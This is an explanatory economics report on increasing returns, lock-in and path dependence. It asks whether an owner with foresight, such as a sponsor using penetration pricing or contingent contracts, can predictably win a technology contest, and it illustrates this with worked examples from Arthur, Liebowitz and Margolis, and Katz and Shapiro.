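# Whether a strategic agent can turn increasing returns into a predictable advantage

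## Increasing returns, early luck and the argument from foresight

A product, technology or position has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive to new adopters as more people adopt it. Textbook economics mostly deals with diminishing returns. A coffee planter who expands has to use worse land, so costs rise, and many planters end up sharing the market in proportions that an economist could estimate from the supply of good land and the taste for coffee. With increasing returns, whatever is ahead tends to get further ahead. One side usually takes most of the market, and a small early lead can decide which side. The economist W. Brian Arthur, who built the best-known model of the process in the 1980s, concluded that chance can decide the winner and that nobody can predict it in advance.

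A natural reply is that chance decides these contests only when nobody is trying to win. Someone who understands the process and can afford to lose money for a while could buy the early lead, and increasing returns would then extend it. If so, an agent with enough foresight has an advantage that is predictable before the contest starts. Assessing this reply requires some vocabulary and a detailed look at Arthur's model, which shows where the luck comes from.

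### An island of new drivers

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, describes an island where cars arrive at more or less the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers have no preference for left or right as such, but each wants to use the same side as the others, so the left becomes a better choice with every driver who takes it. This form of increasing returns is a *network effect*, because the gain comes from other users of the same thing. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field, distinguish direct network effects, where users gain from one another as speakers of a language do, from indirect ones, where having many users attracts sellers, who in turn make joining more worthwhile. There would be an indirect effect on the island if dealers began to stock only cars built for driving on the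 left.

The drivers already on the left are the left's *installed base*. For a few days the two installed bases might stay close in size. Then one side gets far enough ahead for its lead to grow by itself, which is *tipping*. Once every newcomer joins the majority regardless of which side they prefer, the island has reached *lock-in*, and the lead no longer reverses by itself. Paying a few drivers to use the other side would get them hurt without changing which side everyone else uses.

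Which side wins may depend on a dog that ran into the road in the first week, or on where somebody put a traffic light. Knowing the drivers' tastes completely would not help a forecaster, because those tastes are the same under either outcome. Economists call such an outcome *path dependent* because it depends on the order of earlier events, and nobody can predict it from the starting conditions alone. Railway track gauge is an example. In an encyclopedia article on path dependence, Douglas Puffert of the University of Warwick traces the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches to the coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Engineers have usually preferred a broader gauge, but more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's because a new line gains by matching the lines it connects to.

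Network effects are one of several sources of increasing returns. Arthur (1996), in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business*, adds development costs, which a seller can spread over more copies (the first disk of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million and each later one $3), and the training that users put into a product and do not want to repeat. The 1983 paper gives more weight to learning, such as the quick improvement of supersonic aircraft once actual designs had flown.

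### Arthur's model of two technologies

The model dates from the 1983 working paper and appeared in a journal six years later, in Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. A very large number of adopters choose between them one at a time, in random order. Each has to choose as soon as their old machine stops working, and never switches afterward. Half of the adopters are R-types, who have a natural preference for A, and half are S-types, who have a natural preference for B.

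Arthur writes the payoffs in symbols. Puffert's adaptation of the model puts numbers to them, with a taste worth 2 units and a gain of 0.1 for each earlier adoption. If *a* people have already taken A and *b* people have taken B, the next adopter faces these payoffs:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

Suppose an R-type arrives first. Its payoff is 10 from A and 8 from B, so it becomes A's first adopter. An S-type comes next and chooses B, because its payoff is 8.1 from A and 10 from B. As long as the two technologies have similar numbers of adopters, each agent chooses the one it prefers by taste.

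An S-type chooses A over B only when 8 + 0.1*a* exceeds 10 + 0.1*b*, which means *a* − *b* must exceed 20. This threshold is the strength of the taste divided by the gain per adoption, 2 ÷ 0.1, so a network effect half as strong would raise it to 40. In Puffert's example, A has 80 adoptions and B has fewer than 60, so A is now the better choice for everyone, including the people who like B, and both types choose it from then on. Each new adoption increases A's payoff advantage by another 0.1, which is why Arthur finds that a small subsidy or tax can no longer shift the market after this point. B locks in the same way if it gets more than 20 ahead.

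Inside that band, A's lead goes up by one whenever an R-type arrives and down by one whenever an S-type does, like the running score in a game of coin tossing. This is a random walk with two absorbing barriers, edges that the lead cannot come back from. The walk reaches one of them with probability one, so the two technologies cannot share the market forever. With these numbers, reaching a barrier takes over 400 adoptions on average, because a fair walk needs *d*² steps on average to get a distance *d* from its start.

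The chance that A wins equals A's distance from B's barrier divided by the width of the band. At the start that is 20/40, or one half. If A happens to pull 10 ahead, it rises to 30/40. Before the contest begins, the best forecast gives each side an even chance, and the winner becomes easier to predict as a lead grows.

Arthur's imagined observer cannot predict the winner because he knows both payoff schedules and the share of each type, but not the order in which people will arrive. Arthur uses "historical small events" to mean whatever lies outside that observer's knowledge, and he grants that someone with infinitely detailed information could presumably work out the winner in advance. The order of arrival has a lasting effect on market shares only under increasing returns. Under constant or diminishing returns, the same random queue takes the shares towards fifty-fifty, so the observer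 would not need to know the order.

The coin toss also depends on symmetry, so the outcome is hard to foresee only when the contest is close to even. Arthur mentions that the walk drifts when one type is more common, and the effect is large. If 55 of every 100 adopters were R-types, the chance of A winning would be 1 ÷ (1 + (0.45/0.55)²⁰), or about 98 percent.

### The argument from foresight

Arthur is explicit that his model leaves out strategic behavior. Adopters cannot wait for returns to rise, because their old machines have stopped working. Their payoffs depend on earlier adoptions but not later ones, so they have no reason to predict what others will do. The technologies are open to all, nobody owns, prices or promotes them, and they compete only in what he calls the "unconscious, passive sense". At the end of the paper he asks what would happen with strategic manipulation, which he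 considers likely when the competing technologies are products, but he leaves the question open.

The randomness was also a deliberate choice. Theorists had long known that increasing returns allow several possible outcomes, but they had no accepted explanation of how one of them comes about. Arthur (1994), in his *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, recalls that one fashionable solution was to add axioms that would determine the outcome. He found this artificial and instead let the outcome depend on chance events magnified by positive feedback. That is a reasonable way to model an unowned technology, but it is much less obviously right when the technology has an owner.

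Many technologies have a *sponsor*, an owner who can lose money on the technology now because it will collect the profit if the technology wins. *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) models contests between standards with sponsors of this kind. Sponsors usually use *penetration pricing*, which means selling a product below cost or giving it away early to build an installed base. Netscape gave away its web browser and, according to Arthur (1996), won 70 percent of the market. Novell heavily discounted Netware, its system for connecting office computers, and also set up incentives for outside programmers to write software for it. It was therefore spending money to start an indirect network effect as well as a direct one.

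If technology A has a sponsor and the model is otherwise unchanged, the sponsor can secure the market by paying early S-types to take A. It knows that a lead of about 20 is enough, that an S-type who arrives at the very start gives up only 2 units by taking A, and that this sacrifice shrinks with each adoption of A. R-types take A anyway, so both types now choose A from the start, and the order of arrival no longer matters. After about 20 adoptions the sponsor can stop paying, because lock-in keeps later adopters on A, however many arrive. An observer who knew that A had a patient owner and B had none could have predicted the winner before anyone arrived, without knowing the order of arrival.

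If the sponsor kept converting just one S-type in ten, an even split would become 55 to 45, and by the arithmetic above the chance of winning would rise to about 98 percent.

The argument is strong because it is consistent with nearly everything Arthur found. It depends on lock-in, since a lead that did not sustain itself would not be worth buying. But on this view, increasing returns make the outcome unpredictable only where the adopters are short-sighted and the technologies have no owners. Arthur's own writing is compatible with this. In 1996 he described a firm as getting ahead "by chance or clever strategy", and in 1983 he advised governments with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset, when timing matters most. Farrell and Klemperer (2001), in an earlier draft of *Coordination and Lock-In*, allow that when people adopt in sequence and with perfect foresight "the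 outcome may become predictable". Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, used the point about ownership and foresight directly against Arthur, and a more recent and more ambitious version replaces the sponsor with an agent that has superhuman foresight.

The argument from foresight is strongest when the foresight belongs to an owner, who has something to gain from the final result and a budget to influence it. Adopters who look ahead may only make things worse. Arthur's 1989 article finds that rational expectations about later adopters' choices can strengthen the tendency to lock in, and the working paper adds that a belief about the likely winner can fulfil itself even when it has little basis.

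### Winning, profiting and being foreseeable

"A planner has a predictable advantage" is a slippery claim, because it can be true in one sense and false in another.

Whether the agent will probably win is a question about its odds, regardless of cost. A sponsor with enough money might push its chance close to certainty by paying every adopter for as long as it takes.

A firm that wins the market may still not make a profit. America Online gave away free services and built a lead of more than 4.5 million subscribers, but Arthur, writing in 1996, could not yet tell whether it would ever profit from them. IBM let other manufacturers copy its personal computer, and the design locked in the market, but IBM ended up with a small share of the proceeds. Farrell and Klemperer give a more general reason for concern, which they call *competition for the market*. Rivals who foresee the profits of lock-in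 compete for them in advance by charging low prices, and so may pass much of the gain to early buyers before any firm has earned it.

Another question is whether an outsider with no stake in the contest could have named the winner from what people knew at the start. In the lopsided queue of 55 R-types to 45 S-types, the outsider could have done so, although nobody planned anything. With two equally rich sponsors, both following excellent plans, the outsider might be sure that one of them will take the market but have no idea which. A sponsor that knows its own budget and its next product can also be rightly confident of a win that surprises everyone else. The personal computer market of the early 1980s shows how strategy and surprise can go together. Arthur writes that nobody could have predicted which operating system would dominate before Microsoft agreed in 1980 to supply DOS, its operating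 system, for the IBM PC. That agreement was a strategic move by two firms, but an outsider may have found it no easier to foresee than a run of luck.

Economists have argued far more about whether markets lock in to the worse technology than about whether a strategic agent can predictably win. Puffert notes that the division of rewards between winners and losers is a separate issue from efficiency, and this report is concerned with the winner's side. Here, a *predictable advantage* means a high probability of winning that someone can state before the contest starts, with profit counted separately. The questions about odds, profit and the outsider's forecast apply to every model, market contest and experiment below, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

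## One owner in Arthur's adoption model

Liebowitz and Margolis add the owners that Arthur's model leaves out. They argue that an owner who can see where increasing returns lead will pay early adopters, recover the money from later ones, and so keep the market from settling on a bad choice. They were asking whether markets make avoidable mistakes, but the same reasoning supports the claim that a planner can win predictably, and Arthur's numbers are enough to calculate what winning would cost. In the simplest case, only one technology has an owner. A rival owner who also subsidised adopters would raise the cost.

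### The price of a lead

In the contest between R-types and S-types, an S-type gives up 2 − 0.1*d* units by taking A when A is *d* adoptions ahead, so A's owner has to offer a discount slightly larger than that. The first adopter needs 2 units, the eleventh needs 1 and the twentieth needs 0.1, ignoring the small extra amount that breaks the tie. The first twenty discounts add up to 21 units, and after that everyone takes A at full price.

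This assumes that the owner cannot tell the two types apart and gives everybody the discount. About half the money is wasted, because R-types would have taken A anyway. An owner who can recognise S-types and discounts only for them spends about 10.5 units on average. If the owner can also charge R-types extra, the net cost may be zero, because an R-type would pay a premium of up to 2 + 0.1*d* for A, which covers an S-type's discount.

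Even the owner with a single price gets its money back quickly. Once A is more than 20 ahead, each adoption increases S-types' preference for it by 0.1, so the owner can raise its price by the same amount. Ignoring interest, it has recovered the 21 units by the forty-first customer, and what it earns after that is profit. In a market with thousands of adopters, the outlay is trivial.

Arthur's paper has a second payoff table, with only one type of adopter. If *n* people have already taken a technology, the next adopter gets 10 + 0.1*n* from A or 4 + 0.3*n* from B. The first adopter takes A because it pays 10 and B pays only 4, and this choice raises A's payoff for the next one. A therefore wins whatever the order of arrival, even though B would pay more in a large market. An outsider could easily predict this result, and Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Arthur does not count it as path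 dependent.

Now suppose that B has an owner. It has to pay the first adopter 6 units, the second 5.7, and so on down to 0.3 for the twentieth, or 63 units in all. The next adopter gets 10 from B, the same as from an A that nobody has tried, and from then on B is ahead. So 63 units turn a certain loser into a certain winner. Waiting is expensive in both contests:

| Starting position | First discount | Adopters who need one | Total cost |
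|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, level start, A has the owner | 2 | 20 | 21 |
| Two types, B already 10 ahead, A has the owner | 3 | 30 | 46.5 |
| Second table, nobody on A yet, B has the owner | 6 | 20 | 63 |
| Second table, 30 people already on A, B has the owner | 9 | 30 | 139.5 |

All of this depends on the gains continuing long enough. Arthur notes in his 1983 paper that two technologies can share a market if learning runs out and their returns level off. If A's advantage from being ahead were capped at 1.5 units, it would never outweigh the S-types' taste for B, which is worth 2, and they would go back to B whenever the owner stopped paying.

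### Liebowitz and Margolis on foresight and ownership

Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees, according to what people could have known and done about it. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, like a childhood decision to part one's hair on the left. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third degree, people end up on a bad path although someone knew of a better one and had a feasible way to reach it. They consider only the third degree a market failure, and they expect it to be rare because whoever knows about the better path can make money by moving people onto it.

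They argue that the market can settle on A when B is better only if three things are true at once: adopters know little beyond their own payoff today, somebody knows the rest of the payoff table, and that person fails to profit from knowing it. That person need not own B at the start, since they could buy the rights at a price that reflects everyone else's low expectations.

They also noticed that the table is ambiguous about whether early adopters benefit when others join later. If early adopters do benefit, as with a shared standard, a hundred well-informed buyers could all choose B without any help, because each can see that B is better for everyone once more than thirty people adopt it. If they do not, which is what Arthur intended, anyone who sees that payoffs rise with adoption will want to adopt last, and it is hard to see how either technology gets started.

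Liebowitz and Margolis propose land ownership as the solution to this second problem. Suppose A and B are towns and the adopters are firms that gain from having neighbours. A landowner in B can offer the first firms long leases at low rents, subsidise roads, or pay them to come, and then collect higher rents from the firms that follow. If 100 firms are expected, Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the landowner in A could profitably invest up to 1,450 units and the one in B up to 2,090. The figure for B should be 1,750, because they count one step of the table too many, but the landowner in B could still invest more. They conclude that the site which creates more wealth has the advantage, even if its owner is somewhat worse at collecting the proceeds.

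That conclusion holds only if both technologies have an active owner. Against a passive rival, B's owner can win at a profit even where A would have been better overall. In a market of 50 adopters, A would produce 622.5 units in total and B only 567.5. But each adopter compares B with an A that nobody has used yet, so B's owner needs to leave each of them only 10 units, or 500 in total, and keeps the other 67.5. Here foresight and ownership make the owner win, whichever technology it owns. Farrell and Klemperer report a similar bias from Katz and Shapiro's model of competing standards, where the outcome favours a product if it is the only one with a sponsor.

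### What owners do not know or control

Arthur's defenders accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone in a real market has the table. In his *Foreword* to Arthur's collected papers, Kenneth Arrow (1994) gives learning by using or doing an essential role in the theory, and such learning is difficult to do in advance. Puffert quotes Arrow as also saying that the approach applies where "expectations are based on limited information". If B's owner also believes that A will always pay more, it has no reason to spend the 63 units.

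A smaller error can also be costly. Suppose the owner in the two-type contest believes that each adoption adds 0.1, but the true figure is 0.05. Lock-in then takes a lead of 40, not the 20 the owner planned for. If the owner pays whatever discounts turn out to be necessary to reach a lead of 20 and then stops, it will have spent 30.5 units and have only a 75 percent chance of winning instead of the lock-in it expected.

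The economic historian Paul David, who developed the idea of path dependence alongside Arthur, attacked the three degrees. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) argues that the third degree is close to empty by definition, because people who all knew they would gain from a switch, even after paying all the costs of arranging it, would already have switched. He uses "lock-in" to describe outcomes that might be good, bad or no different from the others.

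David also argues that "accidents of history" need not be random or irrational. In the cases he discusses, the first movers acted deliberately and usually for profit, but they had a "myopic" view of the process they were starting. The Remington engineers who finished the first commercially successful QWERTY typewriter did not foresee that others would write touch-typing manuals. Even Thomas Edison, who was unusually good at thinking about whole systems, did not anticipate that someone else would invent an efficient converter to link direct-current supply to distant users through an alternating-current network.

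This is good evidence that early movers cannot design the best long-run system, but weaker evidence that an owner cannot win. Remington's keyboard became the standard although its engineers had not foreseen touch typing, and an owner in Arthur's model needs to know only roughly how large a lead will sustain itself. David's advice that governments keep options open until people know more is a bigger problem for an owner who wants to win. An owner who waits misses the time when a lead is cheapest to buy, but one who buys early may commit to payoffs that nobody knows yet.

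Puffert argues that competing firms have imperfect control as well as imperfect foresight. They look ahead and try to steer the result, he says, but they do not control all the circumstances that affect it. He grants that where a firm has controlled the direction and outcome, the process was not, strictly speaking, path dependent. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often an owner has that much control.

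Britain's small coal wagons show what can happen without a single owner. Puffert cites historical research estimating that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. But ownership of the old wagons was scattered among collieries and others, railways had to carry them or pay compensation, and the railways would have saved little until a large share of the wagons had gone. The old wagons stayed in use until the state nationalised both the railways and the collieries after the Second World War. As single owner, the state then fixed the problem fairly quickly, which is consistent with Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, but the difficulty had been in becoming the single owner.

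Arthur had considered a partial substitute in 1983, which was to give early adopters limited rights to compensation from later users. He was not hopeful, because a right over one narrow variant of a technology is easy to get around, and a right over the whole technology, such as all steam propulsion, discourages others from exploring it.

### An owner who can only tilt the odds

Most owners have some control over adoption, but not complete control. They can advertise, discount and recruit distributors, and still lose many customers. In a simple model of this, A's owner wins each adopter with probability *p*. A's lead goes up by one with each win and down by one with each loss, until one side is *k* ahead and the market locks in.

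The chance of winning follows from a short argument. Take any sequence of adoptions that ends with A ahead by *k*, and swap every A in it for a B. The result is a sequence that ends with B ahead by *k*. The original has *k* more As than Bs, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Since this is true of every such pair, A's chance of getting *k* ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

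| Chance of winning each adopter | Lock-in at 5 ahead | At 10 | At 20 | At 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With lock-in at 20, an edge of one percentage point per customer raises the owner's chances from 50 to 69 percent, and an edge of five points makes the owner a heavy favourite.

The edge helps much less when lock-in comes quickly. An owner who wins 55 percent of customers wins 98 percent of markets that lock in at a lead of 20, but only 73 percent of those that lock in at a lead of 5. The threshold falls from 20 to 5 if each adoption adds 0.4 instead of 0.1. Stronger increasing returns therefore make the outcome depend more on luck in this model.

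A small edge outweighs luck only over many adoptions. With a threshold of 5, the contest lasts about 23 adoptions on average. The owner's edge adds only about 2 to its lead in that time, while luck typically moves the lead by about 5 in either direction. With a threshold of 20, the contest lasts about 193 adoptions, so the edge adds 19 while luck typically moves the lead by about 14.

Strong increasing returns lower the cost of winning for an owner in full control, who can reach every early buyer. When each adoption adds 0.4, the owner pays discounts of 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so the whole market costs 6 units instead of 21. Strong increasing returns also make the attempt risky for an owner who can reach only a few early buyers.

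Paying one S-type in ten gives the owner a 55 percent chance of winning but costs about 14 units on average, more than the 10.5 needed to pay every S-type at the start and win for certain. Spending slowly costs more because it keeps the lead small for longer, and discounts are most expensive when the lead is small. An owner with the money and the access is therefore better off buying the lead outright. Spending gradually makes sense mainly for an owner who can't reach most of the buyers.

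### Why early help is cheap

The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is the standard illustration of why an early push has more effect than a late one. The urn starts with one A ball and one B ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same kind, and repeats this indefinitely. Each ball represents an adoption, so the technology with more adoptions is more likely to get the next one. Arrow singles out Arthur's work with probability theorists on more complicated versions of the urn.

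A's share of the urn eventually settles at a random value. On average, that value equals A's share at the start, because the expected share after any draw is the same as the share before it. Adding one A ball at the beginning changes the urn from (1,1) to (2,1) and raises A's expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3. Adding one when the urn holds 50 of each raises it only to 51/101, or about 0.505. A's owner would have to add 50 balls at that stage to raise it to 2/3.

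The early ball gives A a 75 percent chance of ending up with more than half the urn, compared with 54 percent for the late ball. Even help at the best possible time therefore leaves A without a majority one time in four.

In the urn, the next draw depends on A's share of the balls, which one ball hardly changes once there are a hundred. Adopters in Arthur's two-type contest respond instead to the absolute size of the lead. In the evenly matched version, with lock-in at a lead of 20, one extra adoption raises A's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points on the first day, and by the same amount a year later if neither side is yet ahead. Acting early is still wise because one side will probably be ahead by then. If B leads by 10, A's cost of winning rises from 21 to 46.5.

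### Paying with promises

So far the owner has had to spend money because Arthur's adopters care only about earlier adopters. Farrell and Klemperer think this assumption suits learning by doing better than it suits most network effects, where early users also gain from those who join later. Dropping this assumption can make entry much harder for a newcomer. In the second payoff table, a buyer who expects 99 others to choose A compares 19.9 units from A with 4 from B, so the first discount is 15.9 units instead of 6.

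But it also lets B's owner offer a *contingent contract*, which sets a price that depends on how many other buyers accept, so that joining is worthwhile for each buyer whatever the rest do. Suppose there are 100 buyers, each buyer's payoff depends on the final number of users, and production costs nothing. B's owner promises every buyer who joins a net payoff of 21 units. If only one person joins, B is worth 4 to that person and the owner has to pay them 17. If all 100 join, B is worth 33.7 to each, and the owner can charge each of them 12.7.

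No buyer can get more than 19.9 from A, so accepting is each buyer's best choice whatever they expect the others to do. All 100 accept, and the owner collects 1,270 units. The promise of compensation leads everyone to accept, so the owner never has to pay it. But buyers must believe that the owner would pay if it had to. If only 29 people accepted, it would owe them about 249 units in total.

In theory, this is the cheapest route to a predictable win. The owner spends nothing and does not need to wait for a lead to build up, but it must know what buyers want. Park (2003), in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities*, studied the case where it does not. Each person in his model knows privately how reluctant they are to join a network, and the organiser knows only how reluctance is distributed in the population. Turnout can then be low simply because many people happen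 to be reluctant. The organiser cannot rule this out with a clever promise, and will sometimes have to pay.

Park shows that a fairly simple scheme still gets the network started. Everyone who joins pays a fixed fee, and the organiser splits a fixed prize among them. With a fee of 10 and a prize of 100, five members would each gain 10, while twenty would each lose 5. The subsidy is largest when membership is low, which is when people most need a reason to join.

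The scheme's expected cost depends on *t*, the reluctance of the most reluctant person the organiser wants to bring in. With *M* people, the expected cost is −*M* × *F*(*t*) × *V*(*t*), where *F*(*t*) is the chance that any one person is less reluctant than *t*, and *V*(*t*) is what the person at the cutoff expects to gain from the network itself. In the largest network that could sustain itself without help, that person expects to gain nothing, so *V*(*t*) and the expected cost are both zero. A public organiser could aim for that network and break even on average. A profit-seeking owner would earn nothing there, so it stops at a smaller network, where the person at the cutoff still gains something the owner can charge for.

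This limits how much the owner can build more than it limits whether the owner can succeed. Under a suitable scheme, the network forms in the only symmetric equilibrium, so its formation doesn't depend on people being optimistic. But in Park's model, the only alternative to joining is to stay out altogether. The model doesn't include an established rival whose users would have to give something up to switch, which is the case where a newcomer would most want such a contract.

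Farrell and Klemperer observe that these contracts "do not seem the norm in network markets" and suggest several reasons. A new firm may not have the money to honour its refunds if the network fails, and buyers may suspect fine print. Very low or negative prices attract people who take the product for the payment and never use it, which does nothing for other users, since most network benefits come from use. When the rival is established, buyers may lose a lot by giving up the old network, and the seller may find it hard to observe how much. Firms sometimes achieve part of the same effect by charging for usage, so that customers pay little while the network is small and more as it becomes useful to them. Farrell and Klemperer suspect that firms avoid the full contracts because the contracts are problematic, not because there is no coordination problem to solve.

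## Two owners competing over two periods

A single owner can buy the lead cheaply in Arthur's market because nobody bids against it. In Katz and Shapiro's 1986 model, the rival technology can have an owner too. The model has only two periods, so it is simple enough to solve exactly. Equally large groups of buyers arrive in each period, and each person buys once and cares about the final size of the network. Katz and Shapiro assume that buyers who arrive together coordinate on whatever is best for their group.

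The notation here is close to Farrell and Klemperer's. A unit of technology A costs *a*₁ to make in the first period and *a*₂ in the second, and a unit of B costs *b*₁ and *b*₂. The first-period winner has a network advantage *D*, which is how much more a late buyer gets from a network of early and late buyers than from one with only late buyers. The products are otherwise identical, so "better" means cheaper to make.

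Take *a*₁ = 4, *a*₂ = 6, *b*₁ = 5.5, *b*₂ = 5 and *D* = 3. A is cheaper today and B will be cheaper tomorrow. Over both periods, A is slightly cheaper, with a total cost of 10 against B's 10.5. (If A's quality fell behind B's, the effect would be the same as a rise in A's cost, provided all buyers value quality equally.)

### The second-period prize

We solve the model by starting with the second period. Suppose A won the first group. B's owner will cut its price to its cost of 5, but A's network is worth 3 more to each buyer, so A can charge just under 8 and still win the second group. After paying its cost of 6, A earns 2. If B won the first group instead, A would offer its product at 6, and B could charge just under 9 and earn 4. In both cases the late group buys the same product as the early one, because the network advantage of 3 outweighs the cost difference of 1.

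Winning the first group is therefore worth *b*₂ − *a*₂ + *D* = 2 to A's owner and *a*₂ − *b*₂ + *D* = 4 to B's owner. An owner who loses the first group earns nothing later, so each should accept any loss on early buyers smaller than the value of winning them. A's owner will cut its first price from 4 to 2, and B's owner will cut from 5.5 to 1.5.

B wins by charging just under 2, the lowest price A will offer. It loses 3.5 on each early buyer but earns 4 on each late buyer, a profit of about 0.5 on each pair of early and late buyers.

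Competing suppliers of an unowned technology can't profit from selling below cost early to enlarge the installed base. Choi and Thum (1997) explain in *Market Structure and the Timing of Technology Adoption with Network Externalities* that if one supplier did this, the others could sell the same technology to the late buyers, and competition would eliminate the gain. The price therefore stays at cost in both periods.

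### Who wins under each kind of ownership

The contest has five versions, which have the same costs but differ in who owns what and whether the loser stays in the market. The last version also assumes that a late buyer with no alternative would pay the first-period winner at most 10.

| Owners | Lowest first price for A | Lowest first price for B | Winner | Winner's profit per pair of customers |
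|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technology | 4 | 5.5 | A | 0 |
| Only A | 2 | 5.5 | A | 3.5 |
| Only B | 4 | 1.5 | B | 2.5 |
| Both, loser stays | 2 | 1.5 | B | 0.5 |
| Both, loser leaves | 0 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 |

The first four rows illustrate Katz and Shapiro's general results. If neither technology has an owner, the one that is better today has the advantage, because early buyers choose it and late buyers follow them. If only one has an owner, that one has the advantage and may win even if it is inferior, as B does in the third row. If each has its own owner, the one that will be better tomorrow has the advantage.

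That last result is less obvious. Each unit of B's future cost advantage counts twice in the bidding, because it raises B's prize by one and also lowers A's prize by one, since A would face a tougher competitor in the second period. B's second-period advantage of 1 is therefore worth 2, while A's first-period advantage of 1.5 counts only once, so B wins even though A would supply both groups more cheaply. Farrell and Klemperer call the effect of future costs on early prices *feed-through*, and here it is stronger than efficiency would require.

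So a forecaster who knows both the costs and who owns what can name the winner before any buyer arrives. Two equally far-sighted owners do not have equal chances, and B's owner could be just as clever in the fifth row as in the fourth and still lose.

### How much of the profit survives a rival owner

When A gets an owner, B still wins, but B's profit falls from 2.5 to 0.5. The difference goes to the early buyers, who pay 2 instead of 4, while late buyers pay 9 in both cases.

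In this version, stronger increasing returns add nothing to the winner's profit when both technologies have owners. If only B has an owner and B wins, the owner's profit is (*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (*a*₂ − *b*₂) + *D*, so each extra unit of network advantage, *D*, adds a unit of profit. If both technologies have owners and B wins, its owner's profit is (*a*₁ − *b*₁) + 2(*a*₂ − *b*₂), which does not depend on *D*. A larger *D* raises the value of winning equally for both owners, so both cut their first-period prices by the same amount, and the gain goes to early buyers.

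*Competition or Predation?* (Farrell and Katz, 2001) gives an example in which the winner takes both groups and earns exactly zero profit. Both firms in that example would rather make their products compatible, and so would both owners here. If everyone shared one network whichever product they bought, A would sell to the early group at 5.5 and earn 1.5, and B would sell to the late group at 6 and earn 1. Both would earn more than in the fourth row, where A earns nothing and B earns 0.5. An owner of B who foresaw the contest might therefore prefer to avoid it, even though B would win.

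### A loser that leaves and a loser that stays

In the fourth row, A's owner stays in the market after losing and limits what B can charge, but earns nothing because it sells to nobody. Farrell and Katz add a fixed cost of staying in the market, such as the research needed to keep a product current. If that cost is small, the firm that would win the second period pays it, and the other firm leaves.

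The winner of the first group then becomes a monopolist. In the example it can charge late buyers 10, which would earn A 10 − 6 = 4 on each of them and B 10 − 5 = 5. A is therefore willing to cut its first price to 0, and B only to 0.5. A wins at just under 0.5, losing about 3.5 on each early buyer and earning 4 on each late one. Future costs now count only once, because an absent rival's costs do not limit the monopolist's price, so the firm with the lower total cost wins. A very small cost of staying in business is enough to change the winner from B to A.

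The outcome changes again if one firm would stay after losing and the other would not. Farrell and Katz mention a firm with related operations in other markets, or with better financing to try again later. Suppose A is such a firm and B is not. If A wins, B leaves and A earns 4 on each late buyer. If B wins, A remains as a competitor and B can charge only 9, which also gives it a prize of 4. B's lowest first price is then 1.5, so A beats it easily and makes a profit of 1.5 instead of 0.5.

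If B is the one that would stay, A's prize falls to 2, because B would still be there to limit its price, while B's prize is the full monopoly profit of 5. A is willing to cut its price to 2 and B to 0.5, so B wins and also makes 1.5. Costs are the same in both cases, and the firm that everyone expects to persist wins. Farrell and Klemperer describe this as a bias toward the firm with a reputation for persistence. Its size depends on how much more a winner can charge as a monopolist than with a surviving competitor, which here is 1 for B and 2 for A.

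A well-funded firm may win partly because its rival expects it to still be competing next year, even if it never has to spend more than the rival would have spent. This is a different kind of advantage from having a good forecast.

### Money, patience and prices that stop at zero

To win in the fourth row, B must lose 3.5 on every early buyer before it earns anything. If its lenders will cover a loss of only 3 per buyer, the lowest first price it can charge is 2.5, and A takes the market even though B's plan was sound.

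B also needs the owners to care enough about the future. An owner's *patience*, or discount factor, is how much it values a gain next period relative to the same gain now, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). The figures so far assume a discount factor of 1. At 0.7, A's prize of 2 is worth 1.4 today and B's prize of 4 is worth 2.8, so their lowest prices are 2.6 and 2.7, and A wins. B wins only if both owners have a discount factor above 0.75. If only B has an owner, a discount factor above 0.375 is enough, so a rival owner roughly doubles the patience B needs.

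Prices may also have a lower limit, since negative prices attract people who never use the product. Let *D* be 6 instead of 3 in the two-owner contest where the loser stays. A would now be willing to lower its price to −1 and B to −1.5. If neither can usefully charge less than zero, both give their products away, and either would make a profit by winning. B can no longer use its extra half unit to outbid A. Early buyers have to choose for some other reason, and if that reason is a small accident, the outcome is again something like Arthur's coin toss, even though both owners are acting strategically.

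A legal limit can have a more predictable effect. Farrell and Katz analyse a ban on selling below cost, which courts and scholars have considered as a remedy for predatory pricing. In the example, the ban would keep A from charging less than 4 and B from charging less than 5.5. A would win the first group at just under 5.5 and then charge the second group 8, for a total profit of 3.5. Compared with no ban, early buyers would pay 3.5 more and late buyers 1 less.

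### Costs that nobody knows yet

All these calculations use second-period costs in the first period, so small errors in those costs matter when the contest is close. With two owners and a loser that stays, B wins only if its second-period cost advantage exceeds 0.75. That advantage is 1 in the example, so A would win if B's second-period cost were 5.3 instead of 5 and both owners knew it.

If the owners learn B's cost only after the first group has bought, B still wins but may lose money. Suppose both owners expect B's cost to be 5, and B takes the first group at a price of 2. B will then keep the late buyers even if its cost turns out to be 5.8, but it will earn 3.2 from each of them after losing 3.5 on each early buyer. B would have been right to predict that it would win but wrong to predict that it would make money.

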